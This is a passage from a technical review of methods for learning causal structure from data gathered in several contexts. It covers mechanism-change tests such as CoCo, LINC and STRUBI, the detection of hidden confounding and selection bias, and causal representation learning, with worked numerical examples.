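Their guarantee for causal directions needs a further assumption, which they describe as faithfulness on another level. Whenever the mechanism of at least one of two linked variables changes, the distribution of the effect and the distribution of the cause given the effect must be dependent across contexts. This assumption can fail. Suppose X and Y each take the values 0 and 1, and X causes Y. Across contexts, the probabilities that Y is 1 given X = 0 and given X = 1 are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The probability p that X is 1 is independent of both and has the density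 6p(1 − p). The table of joint probabilities of X and Y is then uniformly distributed over all possible tables. Swapping X and Y does not change this distribution, so the reversed mechanisms are also independent, and the cause cannot be identified from any number of contexts.

This tie depends on the exact density of p and disappears if p is uniform, so it matters little in practice. Mechanisms that change together are a bigger problem. If a government reform alters both the distribution of a cause and that cause's effect on another variable, independence fails in the true direction as well. The threshold is meant to catch such cases, but choosing it requires judging how much dependence is too much.

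### Two observations per context

CD-NOD has to estimate how whole distributions vary, but Guo and colleagues show that two observations from each context can be enough if there are many contexts. They start from Bruno de Finetti's 1931 theorem about exchangeable sequences, whose joint distribution stays the same when the observations are reordered. An infinite exchangeable sequence of zeros and ones behaves as if someone first drew a parameter at random and then used it to draw each observation independently.

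The causal version concerns pairs (X1, Y1), (X2, Y2) and so on. It requires the sequence of pairs to be exchangeable and, for every n, the values Y1, …, Yn to be independent of the next cause, X(n+1), given X1, …, Xn. The joint distribution of N pairs is then

P(x1, y1, …, xN, yN) = ∫∫ p(y1 | x1, ψ) p(x1 | θ) × … × p(yN | xN, ψ) p(xN | θ) dμ(θ) dν(ψ).

The parameter θ fixes the mechanism of X, and ψ fixes the mechanism of Y. Each context has its own θ and ψ, drawn independently of each other. This makes the claim that mechanisms carry no information about one another a statement about random variables, which data can contradict. Guo and colleagues proved the theorem for variables with finitely many values and conjecture that it also holds for continuous ones.

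The resulting test takes two observations from every context:

- If X causes Y, then X1 is independent of Y2 given X2.
- If Y causes X, then X1 is independent of Y2 given Y1.
- If neither causes the other, then X1 is independent of Y1.

Two weather stations in the same country show why this works. The altitude of station 1 indicates how high the country's stations are, but once we know the altitude of station 2, it doesn't help us predict the temperature there. If we know the temperature of station 1 instead of the altitude of station 2, the altitude of station 1 does help. It then indicates both how high the country's stations are and how warm the country is for a given height, and both affect the temperature we should expect at station 2. So the independence for "altitude causes temperature" holds, and the one for the opposite direction fails.

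In Guo and colleagues' simulation, X is 1 with probability θ, and Y equals X except that it flips with probability ψ. Both parameters come from a Beta(1, 3) distribution, which has mean 0.25. It follows that, among contexts with Y1 = 0, the chance that Y2 is 1 is 0.48 if X1 is 1 and 0.32 if X1 is 0. If we condition on X2 instead of Y1, X1 makes no difference to the chance that Y2 is 1. About 6% of contexts have X1 = 1 and Y1 = 0, so in 1,000 contexts the gap of 0.16 is only about 2.4 standard errors. Guo and colleagues tried between 100 and 4,000 contexts, with 100 repetitions each, and the share of causal directions identified correctly converged to 100% as the number of contexts grew.

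Guo and colleagues used 10,000 contexts for graphs with three variables and 100,000 for graphs with four. Most studies of this kind have far fewer (the protein data had nine conditions). The test needs so many partly because it uses only two observations per context, and Guo and colleagues say that a method that could use more observations per context to make up for having fewer contexts would be a great improvement. Schools or households might supply thousands of contexts with a few observations each, but laboratory experiments would not supply that many conditions.

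The original result requires every mechanism to vary. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (Reizinger, Guo and colleagues, 2024) relaxes this for two variables, proving that, under faithfulness, it is enough for either the cause's distribution or the effect's mechanism to vary while the other stays fixed. The same test therefore covers both sparse and dense change. It fails when neither mechanism varies, because observations from the same context are then no more closely related than observations from different contexts, so the independences implied by both causal directions hold.

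### Choosing the shortest description

LINC selects the causal model that gives the shortest description of the data from all contexts. It builds on the definition of independent mechanisms in terms of compression. To make the description length computable, it restricts the mechanisms to Gaussian processes, a flexible family of smooth functions whose complexity is easy to calculate.

For one variable, one set of candidate parents and one group of contexts, the score is

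L = min over f of (−log P(variable | parents, f) + ‖f‖²) + R.

The first term is the length of the record of how the data deviate from the function f. The second is the complexity of f, which is larger for more irregular functions. R is a further penalty that depends on the values of the parents and not on f. LINC adds these scores over all variables and all groups of contexts and chooses the graph and context partitions with the lowest total. Merging two contexts means encoding one function instead of two, but if the mechanism differs between them, the deviations need a longer description.

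Suppose X causes Y, and the mechanism of Y is the same in contexts 1 to 4 but different in context 5. The shortest description of Y in terms of X then uses two functions, even if the distribution of X changes in every context, because those changes do not affect the mechanism of Y. If the distribution of X does change in every context, a model that predicts Y from one of its effects would need five functions, and each would separate signal from noise less cleanly.

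The guarantees require that all contexts share one graph and that there are no hidden common causes. Each variable must be a function of its parents plus noise, with the same noise distribution in every context. The functions must belong to the Gaussian process family, every parent must have some influence, and contexts in different groups must have different functions. Mameche and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, the score identifies the Markov equivalence class and the true partitions. If the partitions of different variables are also independent, the probability of identifying the whole graph approaches 1 as the number of contexts grows.

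They also give a bound for a finite number of contexts, K. It requires each mechanism to have a fixed number of versions, the rarest of which holds in a context with probability p. If K is at least −2 ln(p)/p², the probability of a fully correct result is at least of the order of

exp(−E × e^(−c)), with c = p²K + 2 ln(p),

where E is the number of arrows. The minimum K is 6 if p is 0.5, 81 if p is 0.2 and 461 if p is 0.1. "Of the order of" hides an unspecified constant, so the bound can't tell a researcher how reliable a particular study would be.

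Neither result shows that independent changes are enough when they are dense. If each mechanism has a fixed number of versions, the versions recur, so many pairs of contexts share a mechanism. The result for unlimited contexts does not require versions to recur, but its independence condition concerns partitions, and mechanisms that change in every context satisfy it trivially. The information about causal direction must then come from the assumptions about the noise. A nonlinear function with additive noise usually reveals the direction within a single context.

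The experiments don't settle the same question either. Most simulations had six variables and five contexts, with 500 observations and two shifts in each context. The functions were nonlinear, the noise was additive, and every method started from the correct equivalence class. LINC, the Mechanism Shift Score and the linear method of Ghassami and colleagues all found the causal directions when there were enough contexts, variables and changes. LINC's advantage was largest in small graphs and with few contexts. With data from one context, only LINC directed arrows that the equivalence class left undirected. In simulated gene activity, where each condition fixed a different gene, LINC did best and the Mechanism Shift Score did poorly.

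Mameche and colleagues also tested LINC on contexts where every mechanism changed and on contexts where none did, and concluded that it works beyond sparse shifts. They attribute its good performance when no mechanism changed to the additive noise, but the same noise could also explain its success when every mechanism changed. A test with linear functions and normal noise would separate the effect of additive noise from that of independent changes.

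On the protein data, LINC directed 14 of the 17 arrows as in the published network, only two more than the Mechanism Shift Score. Mameche and colleagues report F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.90 for LINC and 0.83 for the Mechanism Shift Score, but they seem not to have counted reversed arrows as missed true arrows. Counting them, as the usual formula does, would give 0.82 and 0.71.

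### A preference instead of an assumption

Liang and colleagues dispute that compression identifies anything in methods like LINC. They argue that a graph is identifiable when only one model in the permitted class gives the data the highest likelihood, so the restriction on the class identifies the graph and likelihood alone would find it. This is a fair description of the role of additive noise in LINC. It is less convincing for the test of Guo and colleagues, because Liang and colleagues consider a likelihood in which the parameters in each context are free. Guo and colleagues treat them as random draws, so the two causal directions imply different distributions over many contexts.

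Liang and colleagues propose excluding no distribution and preferring the model with the shortest total description, which is the length of the model plus the length of the data given the model. Sharing a mechanism between contexts shortens the model because it stores the mechanism only once.

In one of their experiments there are ten contexts and 18 candidate distributions for X. Naming a distribution separately for each context takes 10 × log2(18), or 41.7 bits. The alternative is to list the k distributions that actually occur and then assign them to contexts, which takes

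log2 C(18, k) + log2(k! × S(10, k)) + log2(k) bits.

Here C(18, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 18 distributions, and S(10, k) is the number of ways to divide ten contexts into k groups. This comes to 18.3 bits for two distributions, 33.2 for four and 42.6 for seven. Liang and colleagues proved that listing is shorter when k is small compared with the numbers of assignments and candidates, and that the saving is largest for the smallest k, so the sparsest shifts give the shortest model.

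Data can override this preference. An extra distribution is worth adding if it shortens the description of the data by more than it lengthens the description of the model. With ten observations per context, the shortest description tended to use few distributions, whereas maximizing likelihood alone sometimes led to more than there really were. When the true number was seven, the selected number rose as Liang and colleagues added observations.

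In another experiment, X causes Y linearly with normal noise in five contexts, so both causal directions fit perfectly. The true direction needs eight different parameter values: three variances of X, three slopes and two noise variances. Calculating the parameters for the reverse direction gives 11, so a preference for fewer parameters favours the true direction. With only ten observations per context, the shortest description used fewer than eight.

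This gives a weaker kind of causality. X "algorithmically causes" Y if the selected program calculates the distribution of Y from X and contains no step in the opposite direction. Liang and colleagues stress that this is a property of the program, not the data, and they regard the true graph as ill-defined in this setting. Whether X algorithmically causes Y also depends on the description language. A language that stores every joint distribution in a table of the same size gives no basis for choosing between X → Y and Y → X.

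The preference also disappears as the data grow without limit, because the length of the model's description becomes negligible. If both directions fit equally well, the original ambiguity then returns. Algorithmic causality also does not predict the effects of interventions, such as prescribing a drug. Liang and colleagues place it on the lowest rung of Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions, which covers only associations. They propose it for data that do not identify the contexts or the targets, such as the text used to train language models, and consider ordinary causal models more convincing where scientists have randomized experiments.

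### How the other restrictions compare

Researchers need neither sparsity nor independence if they know which mechanisms changed, which part of a mechanism can change, or what form the functions take. The table compares these three restrictions with sparsity and independence. In all five rows, the contexts are assumed to share one graph and have no hidden common causes.

| Restriction | What it assumes | What it identifies |
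|---|---|---|
| Sparse shifts | Some mechanisms stay the same between contexts | Arrows between neighbours when one neighbour's mechanism changes and the other's does not |
| Independent changes | Mechanisms vary without regard to one another, and the reversed ones do not | Arrows between changing mechanisms, given many contexts |
| Known targets | The researcher knows which mechanisms each intervention changed and has data from the unaltered system | Arrows between a target and a non-target, and any that follow from them |
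| Changes limited to noise | The functions are the same in every context | The whole graph, given two additional contexts that differ enough |
| Restricted functional forms | For example, linear effects with non-normal noise, or nonlinear effects with additive noise | Usually the whole graph, from one context |

The assumption that targets are known is most plausible when the researcher has carried out the interventions. Even then, every assumption about the targets or types of intervention rules out some models and so raises the risk of excluding the true one, as Liang and colleagues point out.

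*On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* gives the result for changes limited to noise. This result can apply where sparsity fails, but it does not apply to a drug that weakens a gene's response to its regulators, because the drug changes the function.

Researchers have to apply restricted functional forms to each context separately. Huang and colleagues give an example in which V2 is 0.3 × V1 plus uniform noise in one dataset and 0.7 × V1 plus uniform noise in another. Within each dataset, the residual from regressing V2 on V1 is independent of V1, which correctly indicates that V1 is the cause. In the merged data, the fitted slope lies between 0.3 and 0.7, so the residual still depends on V1 and an independence test rejects the true direction.

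Huang and colleagues combine these restrictions. They first use the changes between contexts to orient edges, which requires no particular functional form, and then apply functional models to the edges that remain undirected. An error in the functional assumption can therefore affect only those edges.

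## How sparse shifts expose hidden common causes and selection

All the restrictions compared so far come with the assumption that every common cause of the measured variables is measured. Researchers can also use sparse shifts to test that assumption. If the true mechanisms change rarely and independently, any two of them should seldom change in the same contexts. When two measured mechanisms often change together, something unmeasured may be affecting both.

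### Why a hidden cause makes mechanisms change together

Suppose that X causes Y and a hidden variable Z affects both:

- X = aZ + noise of X
- Y = bX + gZ + noise of Y

The true mechanisms are P(Z), P(X | Z) and P(Y | X, Z), and each can change without the others. A researcher who can't measure Z has only P(X) and P(Y | X). The variance of X is var(noise of X) + a² var(Z). The covariance of X and Y has two parts: b × var(X), because X affects Y, and a × g × var(Z), because Z affects both. Dividing the covariance by the variance of X gives the slope of Y on X:

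slope = b + a g var(Z) / (var(noise of X) + a² var(Z)).

The table uses a = b = 1 and g = 2. All three variances (of Z and of the two noises) start at 1, and each row after the first raises one of them to 4.

| What changes | Variance of X | Slope of Y on X | Noise variance of Y given X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Variance of Z | 5 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| Noise variance of X | 5 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
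| Noise variance of Y | 2 | 2 | 6 |

A rise in the variance of Z changes only one true mechanism but both measured mechanisms. Mameche and colleagues use the same linear model, but their printed formula for the slope omits a term, which leads them to describe an exceptional case where the slope stays fixed. With the full formula, the slope always changes with the variance of Z if Z affects both variables. In more complicated systems, a measured mechanism could stay the same by coincidence, so Mameche and colleagues assume "shift faithfulness", which means that every change in a hidden common cause changes the measured mechanism of each variable it affects.

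The third row shows that the slope can change even when the hidden cause does not. When X becomes noisier, it carries less information about Z, so the slope falls from 2 to 1.4. Without Z, the slope would stay at 1 however noisy X became. The graph with the context variable E contains the path E → X ← Z → Y, and conditioning on the collider X opens it.

Researchers can sometimes remove the influence of a hidden cause Z if it stays the same across contexts. Ni describes BACKSHIFT, a 2015 method for linear systems with fixed coefficients, which compares covariances between contexts. When the noise of X changes, the variance of X rises by 3 (from 2 to 5) and its covariance with Y by 3 (from 4 to 7). The ratio of these increases is 1, the true effect b, because Z contributes equally to the covariance in both contexts and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. When the variance of Z changes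 instead, the variance of X again rises by 3 but the covariance rises by 9, which gives an incorrect ratio of 3.

### Comparing context partitions

Mameche and colleagues turned this idea into a method called CoCo. For each variable and each pair of contexts, CoCo tests whether the variable's distribution given its measured parents has changed. It uses the results to build the variable's context partition. It then calculates the mutual information between the partitions of every two variables, which measures how much one partition reveals about the other:

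I = the sum, over every group i of the first partition and group j of the second, of (n_ij / N) × ln(n_ij N / (u_i v_j)).

N is the number of contexts, u_i and v_j are the sizes of the two groups, and n_ij is the number of contexts in both. Empty overlaps count as zero. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose X and Y each have one mechanism in eight of ten contexts and another in the remaining two. The table shows what happens when the two pairs of changed contexts overlap to different degrees.

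| Changed contexts in common | Mutual information (nats) | Corrected score | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | −0.2 | 62% |
| 1 | 0.06 | −0.1 | 36% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 6.6 | 2% |

Mutual information is never negative, so even unrelated partitions share some by chance. CoCo therefore subtracts the average mutual information of random partitions with the same group sizes and divides by the standard deviation. Here the average is 0.064 and the standard deviation is 0.066, which gives the scores in the third column.

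CoCo treats this score as normally distributed, which is reasonable for many contexts but not for ten. A normal variable would exceed 6.6 less than once in a billion times, but two unrelated mechanisms that each changed in two of ten contexts would change in the same two once in 45 times. Ten variables form 45 pairs, so if every mechanism changed in two contexts, about one unrelated pair would match perfectly by chance.

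Mameche and colleagues need sparsity as well as independence because their score is undefined when a mechanism takes a new form in every context. If both mechanisms in a pair do this across ten contexts, each context is its own group, and the mutual information is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Shuffling the contexts doesn't change that value, so the chance average is also 2.3, the standard deviation is zero, and the corrected score is zero divided by zero. The same happens if neither mechanism ever changes, because the mutual information, its average and its standard deviation are all zero. The score is also undefined if only one mechanism in the pair takes a new form in every context or never changes.

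If researchers know the causal directions, then as the number of contexts grows, CoCo's false alarm rate approaches the level they chose and its probability of detecting a real hidden cause approaches 1. It can also distinguish one hidden cause shared by three variables from three hidden causes that each affect two of them. With a single cause, the partition of one variable partly explains the overlap between the other two. For larger sets, Mameche and colleagues assume that there are few hidden causes. Explaining joint shifts among ten variables with a separate hidden cause for each pair would take 90 arrows, while one shared cause would take ten.

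If the directions are unknown, CoCo first chooses them with the Mechanism Shift Score. Like a hidden cause, a reversed arrow usually makes measured mechanisms change together, so a wrong direction can look like confounding. Mameche and colleagues proved that the true directions give the least overlap, provided that the number of hidden causes of any variable plus the number of other variables that share them is at most ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p), where p is the probability that a mechanism changes between two contexts. This total can be as high as six if p is 0.1 but only three if p is 0.2, so in the second case a single hidden cause of four variables exceeds the limit.

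### How well CoCo works

The standard simulation had ten measured variables, one hidden cause and ten contexts. Each measured mechanism changed once and the hidden cause changed twice. CoCo identified confounded pairs much better than several versions of FCI, an older algorithm that uses conditional independences to look for hidden causes. CoCo did almost as well with estimated partitions and causal directions as with the true ones.

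Mameche and colleagues then varied the number of changes across 20 contexts, giving CoCo the true partitions. CoCo detected nearly all the confounded pairs as long as each measured mechanism changed fewer than ten times. It still worked when the hidden cause changed as many as 15 times, but failed when that cause changed in almost every context or never changed. False alarm rates were mostly about 10% or lower, but were higher with several hidden causes, because two of these sometimes changed together by chance and looked like one.

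Mameche and colleagues tested CoCo on real measurements, the protein data from immune cells. They removed the protein PKC from the data, which made it a hidden cause of the four proteins it directly affects in the published network. CoCo found all four, along with two others that PKC does not directly affect. But when they removed PIP3 or Erk, the other two proteins that could act as hidden common causes, CoCo did not detect their effects.

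CoCo also reported a hidden common cause of Raf and Mek, whichever protein was missing. The mechanisms of both Raf and Mek changed when the researchers added U0126, which inhibits Mek. Mooij and colleagues list Mek's activity as the reagent's only expected target. Mameche and colleagues suggest that U0126 may also affect Raf directly, or that Mek may feed back to Raf. Neither would be a hidden common cause of the kind CoCo is meant to detect.

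### Measuring the strength of confounding

Reddy and Balasubramanian propose three measures of how strongly two variables are confounded, in addition to detecting confounding. Each ranges from 0 to 1, but the three require different contexts. The last column gives F1 scores from their simulations with 10 to 25 binary variables.

| Measure | What it compares | Contexts it needs | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
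| First | The relation between the variables with and without intervention | Unaltered data, plus hard interventions on each variable that leave the other variable and the path to it alone | 0.77–0.91 |
| Second | The averages of the two variables across contexts | Soft interventions, with both measured mechanisms changing | 0.74–0.87 |
| Third | The average of the effect and its average given the cause | As for the second, plus a known causal direction | 0.68–0.87 |

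The first measure relies on the fact that intervening on X removes the influence of Z on X. In the first row of the linear example, the observed slope of Y on X is 2, but intervening on X would give a slope of 1. The observed slope of X on Y is 0.36, but intervening on Y would give a slope of zero. The observed and interventional results therefore differ in both directions. If Z did not affect Y, they would differ only for interventions on Y, since Y does not cause X. The measure is 1 − e^(−d), where d is the smaller of the two distances between the observational and interventional distributions. It equals 0.23 in the example and zero without confounding.

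Hard interventions on every variable are expensive, and someone who can randomize X already has a direct way to estimate its effect on Y. The second and third measures require less, but they do not isolate confounding. Suppose X causes Y and there are no hidden variables. A change that raises the average of X also raises or lowers the average of Y, so the two averages are associated in contexts where both mechanisms change. The second measure is therefore positive without confounding, although Reddy and Balasubramanian state that it is positive only under confounding. The third has a similar problem, because a change in the effect's own mechanism moves both averages it compares. Sparsity makes such contexts rarer but does not rule them out.

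All three measures also have versions that condition on an observed common cause, to show how much confounding remains. In a simulation with two common causes, conditioning on either one left the second measure positive. In another with only one, conditioning on it reduced that measure almost to zero.

In the simulations, each context had an intervention on one variable, and there were as many contexts as variables. With at least 200 observations per context, the first measure found every confounded pair, but between 17% and 36% of the pairs it reported were not confounded. More observations hardly reduced this error. A method that called every pair confounded would also find them all, so the scores are hard to judge without knowing what share of all pairs were confounded. Reddy and Balasubramanian acknowledge that their measures can require many contexts, because the measures use only contexts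 with the right combination of changes. They also warn that different measures can give different values for the same pair.

### Telling selection from confounding

Mechanisms can also seem to change together because of selection bias, which occurs when some variables influence which cases enter the dataset. The invented Austrian stations have an average altitude of 500 metres and an average temperature of 9 °C. If a neighbouring country had identical stations but published data only from those colder than 9 °C, its published stations would have an average altitude of about 780 metres, and the published stations at 500 metres would average 6.6 °C instead of 9 °C. Both P(A) and P(T | A) would differ between the two datasets, although the stations and the physics would be the same.

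Nanavati and colleagues use the pattern of these changes to distinguish selection from confounding. A change in a hidden common cause alters the measured mechanisms of the variables it directly affects, while a change in selection alters the distributions of all the variables that influence selection, directly or indirectly. In the example, selection depends on temperature, so a change in selection also shifts the distribution of altitude, an ancestor of temperature. If an unmeasured wind pattern affected temperature and snow depth instead, a change in the wind would shift the mechanisms of those two variables but not that of altitude.

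Their method, STRUBI, summarizes the pattern as ancestral coverage:

coverage = number of variables that shift together / number of those variables and all their ancestors.

When selection acts on temperature, the variables that shift are altitude and temperature. These include all their ancestors, so coverage is 2/2 = 1. When the wind is the hidden cause, temperature and snow depth shift, but their ancestors also include altitude, so coverage is 2/3. In general, coverage is 1 under selection and at most k/(k + 1) under a hidden cause of k variables, unless those variables include all their own ancestors.

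That exception is unlikely in large graphs. Suppose each pair of variables has a 30% chance of being joined by an arrow. If a hidden cause affects three of ten variables, chosen at random, the chance that no other variable causes any of the three is about 3%. The chance rises to 72% if the hidden cause affects two of three variables. STRUBI treats such cases as selection because selection then needs fewer arrows to or from hidden variables. This preference for simplicity gives the wrong answer if a hidden variable affects both altitude and temperature.

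STRUBI first looks for groups of variables that shift together, using a rescaled mutual information:

adjusted mutual information = (I − chance average) / (average entropy of the two partitions − chance average).

This measure is 1 for identical partitions and averages zero for unrelated ones. In the example with ten contexts, it is 1 when both changed contexts coincide and −0.03 when neither does. If the average within a group is below 0.1, STRUBI reports no hidden variable. Otherwise, it reports selection if coverage is at least 0.6 and confounding if coverage is lower. The wind example has a coverage of 0.67, so STRUBI would wrongly report selection. Nanavati and colleagues chose the coverage threshold that worked best in simulations with 500 observations per context. The best threshold was 0.46 with 100 observations and 0.71 with 1,000, so a researcher with a different sample size or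 another kind of system would not know which threshold to use.

The main simulations used random graphs with 3 to 13 measured variables, 25 graphs of each size, and twice as many contexts as variables. Selection kept the top 15% of cases. STRUBI made no classification errors when given the true partitions. With estimated partitions, it still did well and clearly outperformed five other methods, including CoCo. It worked about as well with a graph learned from data as with the true graph.

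Several choices made the task easier. Shifts were easy to detect because they moved a variable's average by roughly 5 or 10 units, while the standard deviation of its noise was 0.05. Each measured mechanism changed about a quarter as often as each hidden one, and performance fell when measured mechanisms changed more often. Nanavati and colleagues also chose each set of variables affected by a hidden cause so that at least one ancestor of those variables was outside the set, which excluded the cases that STRUBI cannot classify correctly.

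When PKC was missing from the protein data, STRUBI correctly detected confounding. It identified three of the four proteins that PKC affects directly and two that PKC affects indirectly. To create selection bias, Nanavati and colleagues kept only the cells in the top 20% for PKC and then removed PKC from the data. STRUBI correctly detected selection, and they say it recovered six of PKC's eight ancestors. But PKC can't have eight ancestors in a network without cycles, because at least six of the ten other proteins are effects of PKC.

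With the data left intact, STRUBI also found three pairs of proteins that shifted together: Akt and Mek, PKA and PKC, and Plcg and P38. Nanavati and colleagues attribute these to known interactions between signalling pathways, but the evidence for any dependence is weak. In each pair, one protein changed in only one or two of the nine conditions, and the other changed in those conditions too. Matches this close would arise by chance 17%, 22% and 8% of the time, and there are 55 pairs of proteins in which they could arise. CoCo's pair, Raf and Mek, is not among the three.

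### Detecting confounding when every mechanism changes

Even when every mechanism changes in every context, the values of the mechanisms can reveal confounding, just as they can reveal causal direction. In the linear example, if only the variance of Z varies, the slope of Y on X always equals 3 − 2/var(X), and this relation would be visible across many contexts even if no two had the same variance. If the mechanisms are independent and nothing is hidden, P(X) should not predict the slope.

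Karlsson and Krijthe (2022), in *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments*, look for such dependence by comparing two cases from the same context, as Guo and colleagues do to find causal directions. If a treatment affects an outcome and there is no hidden confounder, one patient's treatment should not help predict another patient's outcome once we know the second patient's own treatment. It does help if, for example, some hospitals have sicker patients, doctors treat sicker patients more often, and severity is unmeasured. One patient's treatment is then evidence about how ill the other patients in that hospital are. If the causal direction is unknown, hidden confounding violates the independences implied by both directions.

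In Karlsson and Krijthe (2025), in *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms*, the comparison is between fitted models. Unconfoundedness means that the measured characteristics of patients include everything needed to adjust for common causes of treatment and outcome. The method has two steps:

1. In each context, fit one regression that predicts treatment from patients' characteristics, and another that predicts the outcome from treatment and characteristics.
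2. Test whether the coefficients of the two regressions are correlated across contexts. Random reshuffling shows how much correlation would arise by chance, and resampling the patients accounts for errors in the fitted coefficients.

For a linear model with normal noise, Karlsson and Krijthe proved that the coefficients are dependent if and only if there is hidden confounding. The result assumes that mechanisms are independent and that either the treatment mechanism or the average of the hidden variable varies between contexts. Both of their papers conclude that variation in the treatment mechanism is enough, which agrees with the third row of the linear example. The method allows every mechanism to change in every context, so it does not require sparsity.

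The newer test detected confounding more often than the earlier one in the researchers' simulations. A simpler test, which only checks whether the relation between treatment and outcome differs between contexts, worked best with few contexts but gave false alarms when the outcome's mechanism changed for other reasons. The regression method gave false alarms when the researchers fitted straight lines to curved relations. They also used records of twins born in the United States between 1989 and 1991, with states as contexts. They kept the real patient characteristics but simulated the treatments and outcomes from five common causes. The new method was the most likely to detect that some of the five were missing, and it gave false alarms less than 5% of the time when all were present.

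All of these methods need several contexts that differ. *Detecting Unobserved Confounders* (2026) criticizes this requirement and proposes a regression test that uses a single context.

### When mechanisms shift together for other reasons

The inference to a hidden cause fails if the true mechanisms do not change independently. Suppose a health reform increases the variation in the doses doctors prescribe and also improves follow-up care, which makes the drug more effective. P(dose) and P(recovery | dose) then both change in every region that adopts the reform. CoCo would find a strong overlap between their partitions, even if doses were randomized in every region.

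The reform is a common cause in the sense that it affects both mechanisms, but it is the same for every patient within a region, so it can't create a misleading correlation between dose and recovery there. Comparing patients in one region still gives the correct effect of the drug. Unmeasured severity can create such a correlation, because it varies between patients in the same region and affects both their doses and their recovery. A joint shift alone does not show which explanation is correct.

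Changes often come in bundles. In *The Revolution Will Be Hard to Evaluate*, Matthay, Hagan and colleagues (2021) analysed 13 databases of social policies on subjects such as parental leave, firearms and tobacco. For 65% of the policies, other policies in the same database explained more than 90% of its variation across places and times. In their simulations, this overlap increased the variance of estimated policy effects by a median factor of 57. The overlap was very high for cannabis policies in American states but low for countries' policies on the rights of sexual minorities, so the risk depends on the subject. The risk is probably lower in laboratories, where researchers can choose interventions separately, but the reagent that changed both Raf and Mek shows that it remains.

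If researchers know about a shared influence, such as which regions adopted the reform, they can compare regions with the same policy and check whether the mechanisms still shift together. This fails when too few regions remain, or when the reform always coincides with something else. Mooij and colleagues give the example of two drugs that doctors always prescribe together. Researchers cannot tell from the data which drug caused a change, but they can still learn how the other variables affect one another. *Strengthening tobacco control research* likewise mentions evaluating clusters of policies instead of individual ones.

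The absence of joint shifts is easier to interpret than their presence. Karlsson and Krijthe found that dependent mechanisms can produce false alarms in their 2022 test but, assuming faithfulness, cannot hide real confounding. If the treatment mechanism clearly varies between contexts and the test finds no dependence, this is evidence against a hidden common cause, whether or not the mechanisms are independent. This holds only if the test had a good chance of detecting one, which usually requires far more contexts than the nine in the protein data.

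## When the causal variables themselves must be learned

All the methods so far start from variables that are already defined and measured, such as altitude or the activity of a protein. Often, though, the causal variables are not measured directly. A camera records pixels, but the causes of interest are the positions of objects. A biologist counts the RNA of thousands of genes, but may want to study a few processes that each affect many genes. Causal representation learning tries to recover the hidden causal variables and their mechanisms from such data. Restrictions on change matter even more here, because without them the data determine neither what the variables are nor which causes which.

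### Why any recoding fits

The usual model has hidden variables z = (z1, …, zd) and a function f that turns them into raw data, x = f(z). This function is smooth, invertible and the same in every context. In context k, the hidden variables have the density p_k(z). Now take any smooth function v with a smooth inverse, and define new hidden variables z′ by z = v(z′). The recoded model is

f′(z′) = f(v(z′)) and p′_k(z′) = p_k(v(z′)) × |det Dv(z′)|,

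where Dv is the matrix of partial derivatives of v, and its determinant corrects for how much v stretches the space. Both models give exactly the same distribution of x in every context. Each new density also factorizes along a graph that links all the new variables, and if mechanisms may change freely, those factors can serve as mechanisms. The new variables therefore fit a thousand contexts as well as the old ones do.

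The argument for measured variables had the same form, but researchers who assumed faithfulness could still learn the Markov equivalence class. Here they don't even know which variables the arrows would connect. However, *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López et al., 2024) shows that two of its models with the same distribution of raw data always differ by a recoding of this kind, with the same v in every context. A restriction on how the hidden variables change between contexts can therefore rule out many choices of v.

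Restrictions within a single context are much weaker. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that if f can be any nonlinear function, the hidden variables are not identifiable even when they are independent of one another.

### How sparsity picks out the axes

Suppose a camera photographs a robot and a ball on a table. The hidden variables are their positions along the table, r and b, which are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Rotating these two coordinates by 45 degrees gives

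u1 = (r + b)/√2 and u2 = (b − r)/√2.

The first is proportional to the midpoint between the objects, and the second to the gap between them. These two variables are also independent and normal with variance 1, so we cannot choose between the two descriptions by assuming that the hidden variables are independent. The table gives the means in four contexts.

| Context | What differs from context 1 | Means of r and b | Means of u1 and u2 |
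|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | The robot is further right | 2, 0 | 1.41, −1.41 |
| 3 | The ball is further right | 0, 2 | 1.41, 1.41 |
| 4 | Both are further right | 2, 2 | 2.83, 0 |

Contexts 2 and 3 each differ from context 1 in one position but in both rotated variables, which makes two changes in the original description and four in the rotated one. Any other rotation also gives four changes, unless it is a multiple of 90 degrees, which only swaps the axes or flips their signs. Sparsity therefore singles out the original axes.

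Counting changes can also single out the wrong variables. With data from contexts 1 and 4 only, two mechanisms change if the variables are the positions, but only one changes if they are the midpoint and the gap. Choosing the variables with the fewest changes would therefore select the midpoint and the gap. As with measured variables, a coordinated change in two mechanisms can look like a sparser change in a different system.

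### Why one invariant mechanism is not enough

In *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023) test whether one mechanism that never changes provides enough information to learn the causal variables when the other mechanisms may change without limit. Their assumptions are generous. A researcher observes a target Y directly but sees the other variables, Z1 to Zd, only through raw data x = g(Z), where g is invertible and the same in every context. Y causes none of the hidden variables, and every mechanism has additive noise. Hard interventions set the hidden variables to every possible combination of values, which gives infinitely many contexts, but no intervention changes the mechanism of Y. The researcher looks for a representation of x and a predictor of Y that together have the smallest worst-case squared error over all contexts.

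If the researcher could observe Z, the true mechanism of Y would be the only solution. With raw data, only the combined function from x to Y is unique. For any invertible Ψ, the researcher can recode the hidden variables with Ψ and use a predictor that first undoes the recoding. The predictions are the same, so the ambiguity doesn't matter for predicting Y, but it leaves the hidden variables almost entirely undetermined.

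Requiring the mechanism of Y to be linear hardly helps. Bing and colleagues give a counterexample in which Y equals Z1 plus noise and the recoding is

Ψ(z) = (z1, z2³, …, zd³).

The predictor stays linear and equally accurate. This recoding keeps the variables separate, and many researchers would accept it as a success. But the same reasoning also allows replacing Z2 with Z2 + Z3, which mixes two variables. One target constrains only one direction in the hidden space, so a researcher would need about as many targets as hidden variables.

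These theorems concern what a search for invariant predictors of Y can find. They do not show that data from such interventions are uninformative, because the search ignores how the distribution of x changes between contexts. Bing and colleagues suggest adding sparsity constraints.

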